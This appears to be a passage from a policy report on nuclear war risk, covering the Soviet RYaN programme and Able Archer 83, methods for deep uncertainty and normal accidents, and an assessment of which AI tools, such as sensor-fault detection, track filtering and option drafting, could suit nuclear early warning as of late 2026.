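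Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the Board suspects that this made a scientific-looking number more credible to them. Anyone judging a modern tool that predicts an adversary should ask which part of its output comes from data and which from an assumption about what the adversary wants. The KGB's assumption was explicit, but a language model could absorb a similar one from its training text without anyone stating it as a premise. McDermott warns that AI models built on human input often magnify human biases.

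Miles doubts that the machine mattered in 1983. He describes RYaN as a research project at a KGB institute, whose staff were still arguing about which signs to include. A month before the NATO exercise of November 1983, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" had not yet been taken. The KGB did not settle the final list of 292 signs until 1986. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, thought RYaN was a waste of time.

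This is hard to reconcile with a model that had been running since the 1970s and sending monthly scores to the Politburo. One guess is that the KGB had a working program that compared national strength while it was still designing a second one to process warning signs, and that the American sources merged the two. Miles has documents from the time, while much of the Board's sourcing on the model is still secret, so the scores need more caution than they usually get.

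### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November, about six weeks after Petrov's false alarm. In the script, the Soviet army had invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. The 1983 exercise included new release procedures and a simulated move through the alert levels. The Board thinks these changes probably made the Soviets more anxious, because their own planning assumed that an attack might begin under cover of an exercise.

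Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. Aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November, commanders suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. The National Security Archive reports that, according to signals intelligence, one Soviet air army's alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

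When signs of the alert reached Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, his commander asked him whether American forces should react. Perroots said there was too little evidence to justify raising their alert level, and it stayed the same. Perroots (1989), in *End of Tour Report Addendum*, called the context of the exercise "relatively benign". But by then he had learned how nervous the Soviets had been, and he was no longer sure what he would have advised if he had known at the time.

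So Perroots may have made the right decision partly because he knew too little. If he had known more and raised the alert, Soviet officers looking for signs of an attack would have found a real sign. The Board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and blamed the lack of guidance, since nobody had told officers in Europe that the Soviets might be afraid. More raw information alone might have made things worse, because loading nuclear weapons is as consistent with fearing an attack as with planning one. Perroots would have needed someone to explain both possibilities. The CIA's reply to his memo supported commanders' requests for more timely warning assessments from Washington.

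### Was there a war scare?

Nate Jones, who ran the National Security Archive's freedom-of-information work, believes that the danger was real. Jones (2013) writes in *Countdown to declassification* that Soviet intelligence was preparing for a possible surprise attack when the exercise took place. In *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed*, Jones (2017) adds that censors have blacked out many of the Soviet steps in the Board's report, so the full story may be more frightening. It could also be less frightening, since the content of the redacted passages is unknown.

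Miles argues that nobody in power in Moscow took the Able Archer exercise for an attack. Warsaw Pact officers knew the script beforehand. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war, and Soviet listeners monitored the channels that would have carried a real order to use nuclear weapons. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner, but its first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business. Miles traces most claims of a near-war to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky described an urgent telegram from Moscow about an American alert, but no historian has found it.

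Miles has strong evidence of what the Soviet Union's allies thought, but weaker evidence of what Moscow thought, because the KGB archives remain closed. The allies may not have known everything, since according to the Board, a secret 1981 agreement let the Soviet Union order their forces into war without consulting their governments. Miles also relies on the memories of retired officials, who are not always consistent. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev said in 1991 that war "was not considered imminent", but according to the Board's report, he said in 1984 that it was.

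The date the alert ended could help settle the argument. Miles puts it at 9 November, the day the exercise script moved to nuclear use, and frightened commanders are unlikely to have relaxed then. The Board says only that the alert was over by 11 November, when the exercise finished, and the flight suspension it describes ran to the 10th.

Outsiders may not get the records that would settle the question. According to the National Security Archive, an American appeals court ruled in 2024 that the CIA could withhold the original of Perroots's memo, although a transcription had been in print since 2021. The Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) reports that the State Department then deleted records of the episode from its published official history.

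Jones and Miles are partly answering different questions. Soviet leaders probably did fear American superiority in these years, and the CIA's own historical study judged that explanation closer to the truth than the theory that Moscow had staged the fear. Some Soviet air units probably also made unusual nuclear preparations in November 1983. But there is little evidence that the leadership believed Able Archer was an attack or considered striking first. Unal and colleagues, who use the exercise as a case study, say that the debate over whether it was a close call "is not pertinent" to their analysis of complexity. The debate does matter for using the case to study misperception, because if Soviet leaders read the exercise correctly, it is an example of accurate perception.

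### What more time corrects

American analysts had months to think about the Soviet alert. In May 1984 they wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and they repeated this judgement in August. The Board criticised their certainty as well as their conclusion. The analysts knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions, and they explained away facts that did not fit. If Miles is right, their conclusion was correct, but they were still overconfident.

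The Board recommended giving each possible explanation two weights, one for how likely it is and one for the harm if the United States wrongly rejects it. The explanations below are the Board's, and the numbers are invented.

| Explanation of Soviet behaviour | Chance it is right | Harm if wrongly rejected | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to slow the American build-up | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
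| A power struggle in the Kremlin | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Genuine fear of an American attack | 15% | 100 | 15 |

The least likely explanation, that Soviet fear of an attack was real, matters most, so it would make sense to avoid provocative exercises even while believing that the Soviets were probably bluffing. This is good advice, but the KGB could have used the same reasoning to justify RYaN. An American attack was unlikely but would have been catastrophic, so every blood drive was worth reporting. The method is safe only if people also consider the harm of acting on the frightening explanation. Cancelling part of an exercise does little harm if that explanation turns out to be wrong, but a pre-emptive strike would cause the war it was meant to prevent.

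Extra days helped the ExComm because its members disagreed about what to do and kept hearing things that could change their minds, such as the general's admission about the air strike. Extra time does much less to correct a belief that everyone in the room shares. McDermott notes that people find it easier to think of reasons why they are right than why they might be wrong, and a longer crisis gives them more time to collect supporting reasons. The KGB asked its stations to report when they had found nothing, which should have helped, but its London station often skipped these reports, and the praise went to officers who had found something.

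Soviet fear had faded by early 1985. The Board thinks this was probably because the attack that leaders had expected for more than two years had not come, and because some of the firmest believers were gone. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, had lost his post, and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had died. When the acting head of the London station raised RYaN with a senior friend in Moscow that January, the friend replied with "a strong Russian expletive". The KGB still kept the programme running until late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

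## Handling uncertainty that cannot be given a probability

The Advisory Board's method of weighing explanations works only if someone can supply a probability for each one. For many questions about nuclear war, there is no good way to estimate a probability, and people who try produce very different estimates.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. A false alarm from a sensor is a risk in this sense, because operators can count how often it happens. Whether a rival will attack in a particular crisis is uncertain, because that crisis happens only once. Under deep uncertainty, people don't know or can't agree on the probabilities, or even the right model. For example, a larger arsenal might make an attack less likely by deterring the enemy or more likely by frightening them, and experts disagree about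 which effect is stronger.

Some statisticians reject Knight's distinction, because anyone forced to bet on an event would reveal a probability for it. That may be true of one person, but it does not help a government whose advisers would bet very differently and have no data to settle the argument.

More information usually helps, but the National Academies warn that it can increase uncertainty by revealing a new way for things to fail. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, learned only in the 1990s that Soviet nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. His reaction was that the world had come "within a hair breadth of nuclear war" (quoted in Toton and Scouras, *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, 2019).

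### Complicated and complex systems

A complicated system has many parts, but they follow a fixed design, so an expert can work out what the whole will do. Toton and Scouras give the example of a Swiss watch. The equipment that sent out NORAD's warnings in 1980 was complicated, and when it reported a false attack, engineers traced the fault to one chip.

Deterrence between two nuclear states is a complex system, in which the parts react to each other and nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole from the parts alone. The chain reaction of alerts that reporters asked about in 1980 could happen even if every officer on both sides followed instructions.

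Unal and colleagues associate complicated systems with "known unknowns", the kinds of failure people can list without knowing how likely they are. They associate complex systems with "unknown unknowns", which people understand only afterwards.

Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, accepts in *Complexity and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2021) that the international security system is complex. But he thinks a country's nuclear forces and command system are mostly just complicated, because their parts do not change strategy in response to each other. That seems right for wires and chips, but it is less true of the people in the system, who may learn to ignore a screen after enough false alarms.

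### Wicked problems

In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at the University of California, Berkeley, described a class of "wicked" problems. People explain the causes of such a problem differently, and their explanation determines the solution they favour. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and no final test shows whether one has worked. Planners cannot proceed by trial and error, because every attempt has lasting consequences, and they have "no right to be wrong". Each problem may also be a symptom of another.

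Unal and colleagues put nuclear policy in this class because experts disagree about the problem as well as the solution. Someone who thinks the main danger is weak deterrence will want forces that can respond quickly, while someone who worries more about accidents will want to slow them down. Each remedy makes the other person's problem worse. Decades without nuclear war fit both views, and no government can test a launch policy to see whether it leads to war.

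Some nuclear questions have right answers, such as whether a satellite can mistake sunlit clouds for missiles, so Unal and colleagues go too far when they conclude that "nobody truly knows who is right or who is wrong". The National Academies recommend separating out narrower questions of this kind, including whether the command system's communications work as intended. Calling the whole subject a wicked problem could discourage people from answering the questions they can.

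### Tracing how things fail

Unal and colleagues study past incidents by identifying the critical points and asking how events could have gone differently at each. For the Norwegian rocket of 1995, they choose three points: Norway's letter announcing the launch, the radar station at Olenegorsk, and the three holders of Russia's nuclear briefcases. If the letter had reached the radar operators, there might have been no alarm. This suggests that centres for exchanging launch notices would be an inexpensive remedy. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up such centres in 1987, but Russia and Norway had no equivalent in 1995 and still had none in 2022.

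The method finds weak points without estimating how likely they are to fail. It also depends on an analyst who already knows the outcome. There is little evidence about the third point, the briefcases.

Engineers use fault trees, which start from a failure and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a command post loses its warning data only when its main line and its backup are both down, and each is down 1% of the time. If the lines fail independently, the post is cut off 0.01% of the time. But if both lines also depend on one power supply that is down 0.1% of the time, the post is cut off about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often. The tree shows that the power supply needs fixing, but only if someone thought to include it.

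An event tree instead works forwards, from a first event such as an alarm to all the possible outcomes. Both techniques have worked well for engineered systems such as nuclear power plants. In *Reflections*, Scouras says they are much less mature for problems in which people adapt, and notes that a US government attempt to apply them to bioterrorism drew sharp criticism. He still thinks drawing the paths to a war without putting numbers on them is useful, because experts can then see where they disagree.

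The National Academies write that a risk analysis needs an "in principle complete" description of the paths to the outcome to be reliable. Nobody can provide that for a complex system with unknown unknowns. A fault tree therefore works well for checking a communications line but poorly for calculating the chance of war.

### Expert estimates of nuclear war

Analysts can also ask experts to estimate a probability. The largest such survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), covered 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. It asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the American public said 10%.

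Martin Hellman, an engineer who contributed to Scouras's *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, puts the risk that deterrence will fail at around 1% a year. He started with one figure he considered clearly too high (1% a day) and another he considered clearly too low (one in a million a year), then moved each towards the other by factors of ten until he could no longer easily rule it out. At a steady 1% a year, the chance of failure over 20 years would be 18%.

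| Who made the estimate | Event | Median estimate | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Hellman | Deterrence fails | – | 1% |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| Experts, 2024 | 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

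The yearly rates differ more than fortyfold, partly because the estimates concern different events. A single bomb would count as a nuclear attack even if it killed fewer than 10 million people. But estimates can also differ hugely when the question is the same. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked for the chance of nuclear weapons reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2030. The median estimate was 0.001% among superforecasters, 0.02% among nuclear experts, and 1% among members of the public.

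Nobody can tell from the record who is right. The experts in 2005 put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. None came, but that was also the most likely outcome if their estimate was correct. Scouras also objects that surveys usually ask one person about the whole problem, when different experts could judge separate parts with more authority. He adds that experts, including statisticians, tend to underestimate their uncertainty.

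Numbers at least show people when they disagree. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30%, but told Kennedy it was "a fair chance". Williams and colleagues write that he reportedly took this to mean the odds were favourable. But the National Academies report that people may trust a precise figure more than a range, which tempts analysts to hide their doubts from the person deciding.

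### What the National Academies concluded

In their 2023 study of risk methods, which Congress requested, the National Academies concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war. Often the only available information comes from experts, who bring their own biases. The National Academies group the many paths to war into seven overlapping classes, including accidental war, unauthorised use and escalation from a smaller conflict. Many of the factors involved depend on each other and on what people perceive and intend.

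No method overcomes all of these problems, and the National Academies call it "unclear" whether an estimate of the overall risk would be useful for policy. They are more confident in comparing options. A decision-maker may find it more useful to know that one measure reduces the risk twice as much as another than to know that the risk is 1%.

### Choosing when experts differ a hundredfold

Suppose one expert puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. A government is considering a crisis communications network that costs $20 million a year and a new set of sensors that costs $1 billion a year. The experts agree that the network would reduce the risk by a tenth and the sensors by three tenths, and that a war would do $10 trillion of damage. All these numbers are invented.

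| | If the risk is 1% a year | If the risk is 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly damage | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Damage avoided by the network (cost $20 million) | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Damage avoided by the sensors (cost $1 billion) | $30 billion | $300 million |

The network is worth buying as long as the risk is above 0.002% a year. Both experts put the risk higher than that, so the government does not need to settle their disagreement before buying the network. The sensors are worth their price only if the first expert is right, so the disagreement matters for that decision.

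Similarly, in the 2024 survey, the experts' estimate of the risk was five times the superforecasters', but both groups preferred the same two policies: a crisis communications network and fail-safe reviews, in which states look for flaws that could lead to accidental use. Experts thought the network would cut the risk by 25%, and superforecasters 15%. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, the respondents thought ending the American president's sole authority to launch was relatively unimportant.

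Deep uncertainty is hardest to handle when people disagree about whether a measure helps at all. The example works because both experts agree that the network reduces the risk. If one of them feared that the network would do more harm than good because an enemy could use it to send forged messages, no estimate of the overall risk would settle their disagreement.

### Scenarios and simulations

Analysts can extend the same test to hundreds of scenarios. They vary the assumptions, such as how many states are involved or whether a leader believes a warning, and look for a policy that does tolerably well in most cases instead of best in one. Researchers at RAND developed a version called robust decision making, which is often most useful for identifying the conditions under which a favoured policy fails. The National Academies likewise advise considering a wide range of outcomes, not just the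 most probable or the worst. The method still depends on someone imagining the right scenarios, because a policy that does well in a thousand scenarios may fail in one that wasn't tested.

A simulation calculates what happens under given assumptions. Military planners have long used models to estimate how many missiles would survive a first strike, which depends mostly on accuracy and numbers. Agent-based models give each simulated person or state rules for reacting to the others, so they can show how an alert might spread between two countries even though neither wants war. There is almost no data for checking a model of nuclear war, whereas forecasters can check a weather model against the next day's weather. People can also act out a simulated crisis, as they did in one run by the European Leadership Network, a London think tank.

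### Do safeguards cause accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where several small faults combined in a way that confused the operators. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that one failure spreads before anyone can stop it. By "normal" he meant that the accidents are built into the system, not that they are frequent. Launch on warning is an extreme case of tight linking, since it leaves only minutes to find a mistake.

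Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Toton and Scouras retell two of his cases. In August 1962 the crew of a B-52 bomber carrying at least three thermonuclear weapons made a navigational error over Alaska. They flew about 1,300 miles without noticing and were within 300 miles of Soviet airspace when a ground station corrected them. During the Cuban missile crisis, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was fitting nuclear warheads to its test missiles. At 4 a.m. on 26 October its staff went ahead with a test launch of another missile without Washington's knowledge. A Soviet observer could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

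Sagan also argued that extra safeguards can create new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the radar went silent the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four thermonuclear bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but one there would have looked like the attack the crew was supposed to report. The NORAD alarm of June 1980 also fits the argument, because the faulty chip corrupted messages that were sent only to check that the lines were working.

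A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, had reached a more hopeful view by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where crews and controllers run dangerous, tightly linked systems with very few accidents. The group credited constant training, backups, leaders who put safety first, and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. Supporters of this high-reliability school can point out that no American weapon has detonated by accident, and that officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes.

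Carrier crews, however, land aircraft thousands of times and learn from small mistakes, while no warning crew has practised on a real attack. Safety habits also fade, as in 2007, when a B-52 flew across the United States with six nuclear cruise missiles that its crew did not know were armed. But Perrow's theory is hard to test, since it does not predict how often accidents should happen, and its defenders can always attribute a long run without one to luck. The record supports Sagan's narrower claim that a backup can cause trouble better than the claim that disaster is inevitable.

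Ford defends redundancy, arguing that having several kinds of missile, bomber and warhead keeps one technical failure or enemy advance from undermining deterrence. He worries mostly that weapons will fail when a president orders their use, while Sagan worries mostly that they will be used without an order. A backup that guards against the first failure can make the second harder to prevent.

### Does complexity theory add anything?

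Toton and Scouras argue that any analysis of how deterrence might fail is incomplete unless it uses complex systems theory, because the whole system can fail when no part has. Their own cases are weak evidence for this, since they classify both the lost bomber and the Vandenberg launch as component-level human errors. The bomber was lost because of a navigational error. The Vandenberg launch is somewhat stronger evidence, because the staff were carrying out a planned test and the danger came from the crisis around them.

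Complexity theory has predicted very little about nuclear weapons. Scouras writes that apparently nobody has modelled the deterrence system, except for abstract calculations of damage from strikes and counterstrikes. Toton and Scouras propose testing the approach on the close calls of 1962, which would be a good start. Unal and colleagues recommend training duty officers to recognise their biases and setting up more centres for exchanging launch notices. Ford recommends limiting the number of nuclear states. These ideas are sensible, but people had supported most of them for decades without complexity theory.

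An inspector who uses the theory would examine the links between parts as well as the parts themselves, and would ask who outside the system might react to it. An inspector who tested only the missile at Vandenberg would have found nothing wrong. A sceptic could object that calling a war "emergent" explains no more than saying that nobody saw it coming, and for predictions that objection is mostly fair.

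### AI as another part of the system

An AI tool gives officers more information, but it also adds a part to the warning system and links it to others. In June 1980 officers recognised that the attack warning was false partly because the command posts were receiving different numbers. If one AI model had produced every post's assessment, the numbers might have matched, and the officers could have taken this as confirmation of an attack. A tool that is more accurate than any single officer could still make the whole system less safe by giving everyone the same error.

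Such an error might also be harder to trace than a bad chip. The National Academies note that in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, small changes in the input can produce large changes in the result, and analysts often cannot work out why. If rival states both used AI to interpret each other's alerts, each tool's advice could also change the behaviour the other was analysing.

An essay published by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that good average performance is not enough in nuclear command and that decision-makers need guarantees about the worst case. Mathematical proofs can provide some guarantees, but only for conditions the designers have specified.

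Anyone judging a proposal to add an AI tool should therefore ask for a fault tree of the warning system with and without it, and check whether sources that are now independent would share software, data or a power supply. The tree will not show every new way the system could fail, so they should also ask how easily staff could switch the tool off and carry on without it.

The National Academies doubt that AI is well suited to decisions in a nuclear crisis, because it has so little data to learn from. They suggest it could instead challenge human analysts in war games. It could propose scenarios that planners had missed, and it would need no link to the live warning system.

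## Choosing which tasks an AI tool may take on

A single AI contract can cover tasks with very different risks. Software that detects a failing sensor and software that recommends a strike might come from the same company and appear on the same screen, but anyone judging the proposal should consider them separately. For each task, it helps to ask what burden on human reasoning the tool would relieve, what data exist to train and check it, whether people could catch an error in time, and whether the tool gives an independent assessment or only repeats evidence officers already have.

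Checking a tool's accuracy takes many cases with known answers. A program that errs 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases in a row right (0.99^300), so a perfect score on 300 cases shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%. Engineers can collect 300 recordings of sensor faults or missile tests, but they have none of a nuclear missile attack.

### Tasks close to the sensors

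Spotting sensor faults is the easiest task to justify. People struggle to stay alert for a fault that might appear once a year, a problem software doesn't have. Warning equipment runs around the clock, so it can supply plenty of data on normal operation and common faults. If the tool wrongly reports a fault, a technician can inspect the equipment and dismiss the report. The tool also gives officers independent information if it monitors things the missile display doesn't show, such as voltages and message formats.

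Software that looks for unusual patterns learns what is normal from peacetime data. A nuclear attack would be extremely unusual by that standard, so the tool might label it a malfunction. When the tool flags a malfunction, officers should check the equipment, but they should never cancel a warning because of the flag alone.

Filtering missile tracks would spare officers from repeatedly dismissing the same harmless objects. According to Agahi, in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Tests, space launches and conventional wars provide many real examples for training such software.

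The average error rate of such a filter can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it wrongly discards 1% of real missiles. In an attack with 200 missiles of familiar types, it would discard about two, and officers would still see the attack. But if the enemy used a new missile with an unfamiliar flight path, the filter might discard all 200 for the same reason. Officers could catch that error only if the discarded tracks stayed visible. The filter also uses data from the same sensor as the original alarm, so it adds no independent evidence.

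An AI tool that combines intelligence would help analysts who cannot read and compare thousands of reports during a crisis. Many reports are available to train it on, but few come with a reliable account of what the other side intended. Agahi points out that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

Combining reports can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If one satellite alarm prompts three agencies to write reports, the software might count four sources when there is only one. A tool that recorded where each claim came from could help by exposing the repetition.

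Agahi uses an example from conventional war to warn against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. In the 2026 war against Iran, the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Bad intelligence can mislead people without any software, but faster targeting leaves them less time to notice the errors.

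### Tasks close to the decision

A tool that predicts an adversary's behaviour could help with one of the hardest parts of a crisis, imagining how the other side sees it. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, suggests that AI could help people "understand escalation pathways", though he rules out letting a computer decide on nuclear use. But there have been only a handful of nuclear crises to learn from, and historians still disagree about what Soviet leaders believed in 1983. If experts can't agree on the right answer forty years later, nobody can check a tool's prediction during the crisis. The tool would also learn from much the same histories and intelligence as the analysts, so its agreement with them would add little evidence that they were right. It would be safer to ask it for several explanations of the adversary's behaviour, and what evidence would distinguish them, than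 for a single forecast.

Drafting options and ranking them need different kinds of checking. A tool that drafts options takes work off planners who are short of time, and they can check whether a draft is feasible, for example whether the aircraft have enough fuel. The president can also ignore a bad draft. A ranking depends on values, such as how much a leader dreads losing the silos. To rank the options, a tool would need a number for that dread, and no data could show that its designers had chosen the right one.

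An AI tool could be used to argue against the favoured view, raising objections that a junior adviser is afraid to raise. People can judge these objections on their merits, without needing a record of past nuclear wars to check the tool against. A weak objection wastes time, which matters little when leaders have a week to decide but a great deal when they have seven minutes. The objections will also be less independent if the same model helped to form the favoured view.

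The effect of a tool that argues against the view people favour depends heavily on what that view is. Stanislav Petrov thought his alarm was false, so such a tool would have argued that the attack was real. To avoid pushing people towards war, designers could instruct the tool to always argue against the irreversible step in a crisis.

Planning exercises in peacetime is the least risky task to give an AI tool, because experts would have months to throw out any unrealistic scenarios it suggested. The US Space Force is already buying something similar. Military Embedded Systems' *AI-powered mission readiness contract signed for U.S. Space Force* reports a $69.2 million award to Slingshot Aerospace for AI-powered mission rehearsal and training. The exercise software should stay off the live network, because in 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens. It should also use a different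 model from any tool it helps to test, because a model is unlikely to write scenarios that expose its own blind spots.

| Task | What it relieves | Data to train and check it | Can people catch an error in time? | Does it add an independent view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting sensor faults | Watching for rare faults | Plenty for common faults, little for new ones | Usually, by inspecting the equipment | Yes, if it reads equipment data |
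| Filtering missile tracks | Dismissing routine false tracks | Many launches, but no nuclear attack | Only if discarded tracks stay visible | No, it reads the same sensor |
| Combining intelligence | Reading and comparing reports | Many reports, few known answers | Over days, but rarely in minutes | No, though it can expose repeated sources |
| Predicting an adversary | Imagining the other side's view | A few crises with disputed explanations | Perhaps never | Very little |
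| Drafting options | Planning against a deadline | Exercises and planning models | Yes, if planners have time to check | Yes, if it finds options they missed |
| Ranking options | Comparing consequences | None for the values involved | No, since there is no agreed right answer | No, it applies the designers' values |
| Arguing against the favoured view | Voicing unwelcome doubts | People can judge each argument | Over days, but rarely in minutes | Partly, if a separate model does it |
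| Planning exercises | Inventing scenarios | Past exercises and false alarms | Yes, over months | Yes, if a separate model does it |

Tools that predict an adversary's actions or rank responses are the least suitable, but a president with seven minutes to decide might want them most.

### Where adoption stands in late 2026

In June, the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects have continued, such as using AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications from cyberattacks. The ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI* describes AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning.

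An AI tool may enter nuclear decisions through missile defence, where the military wants AI soon. In September, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, was looking for software to combine data on space and missile threats. DIU's official notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, asks for a tool that takes in live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. The tool must show results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It would also attribute events to particular adversaries, so it would cover most of the tasks near the top of the table and some of the prediction.

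DIU sensibly requires the software to show its reasoning, a confidence score and the origin of its data, and companies to document their training and test data for the government. But the notice lists a demonstrated ability to validate the model on representative test cases only as a "differentiator", which would help a company win. For nuclear warning, this should be a requirement, because nobody can interpret a confidence score without knowing how often the software has been right.

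DIU also leaves open how much of the work people will do. It wants alerts that support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". A person in the loop has to approve an action, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in. In an automated workflow, the output goes straight to another machine. The same tool could start by giving advice and later trigger actions, without any change to the model. Under the notice, a successful prototype may lead to a larger production contract without another competition, so choices made for the prototype could carry over into production.

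Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, is a much bigger project. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, told the Senate in April that it would cost about $185 billion through 2035 (*Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that outside estimates exceed a trillion dollars. In Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027*, Guetlein described the command system, due in summer 2026, as a "glue layer" on top of the military's existing command systems. DefenseScoop reports that the first large tests, including one in New Mexico in June, focused on this software and on new links between sensors and weapons. In August, further tests still depended on money from Congress.

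Officials and advocates disagree about how much of Golden Dome to automate. Guetlein said in September that in peacetime the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop", with more automation as a threat accelerates. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, wants it to be fully autonomous (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). An advocate quoted by Defense One (2025) would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for firing interceptors and cut the crew from a dozen to two. The Army is starting more carefully. It will first list what people do at each operator terminal, then identify the data involved (Defense News, 2025, *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*).

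In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support Golden Dome but ask who decides that a threat has accelerated. Guetlein's approach also has a training problem. Unless exercises regularly use the automated mode, crews will know the manual mode best and have less practice with the automated one when they need it in a real crisis.

Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, is connected to nuclear warning, though it does not control nuclear weapons. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll told the Senate before he became head of STRATCOM that his command was working with Space Command on the shield's requirements, including "Integrated Threat Warning Attack Assessment", the system that warns national leaders of a missile attack. If missile defence and nuclear warning share software, its settings could suit one and not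 the other. A false alarm in missile defence may waste an interceptor, so designers can accept many false alarms to avoid missing a missile, but a president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons needs far fewer false alarms.

As head of STRATCOM, Correll has spoken about AI in broad terms. In August he listed integrating AI among the tasks of modernising the nuclear forces, and said that decisions made now would serve the country for 50 to 70 years (Salem, 2026, *STRATCOM*). In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he predicted that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage", and said that AI's integration should preserve human judgement. These statements show that the command wants AI, but not which of the tasks in the table it should do.

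Russia may still have the most automated system. *Delegating Destruction* (2026), by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz, describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand. Once someone had activated it, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) explains that three officers would then have launched small rockets to fly across the country and trigger the remaining missiles. Some reports say the system is still in place. Perimeter followed fixed rules and left the last step to people. Because it waited for an explosion, it was less vulnerable to a false warning than a leader who launches before impact.

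Much less is public about AI in other countries' nuclear systems. In 2024, China agreed with the United States that humans must control nuclear weapons. Britain and France have also made public commitments, but Russia has not. These pledges don't show whether a state uses AI to interpret its radar data.

### The case for adding tools

People and existing equipment already make mistakes, so keeping AI out has risks too. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, an American base in Jordan. An attacking drone arrived while a friendly one was returning, nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died. A better classifier might have told the two drones apart.

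Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. Guetlein promises that Golden Dome will "expand decision space". Software might save a few minutes between the satellites' first detection and the call to the president, though it cannot make the radars confirm an attack any sooner.

The benefit of fewer false alarms is easier to defend. If software could reliably dismiss routine signals, officers would have more attention left for ambiguous ones and less reason to start ignoring the screen.

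The best argument may be that people can test software more thoroughly than they can test an officer. Engineers can run a program on recordings of thousands of nights, change one assumption and run it again. With suitable recordings, they could find out before installing it whether it would have mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches, as the Soviet warning system did in 1983. They could not retest Petrov, the officer on duty that night, in the same way because he would already know the alarm was false.

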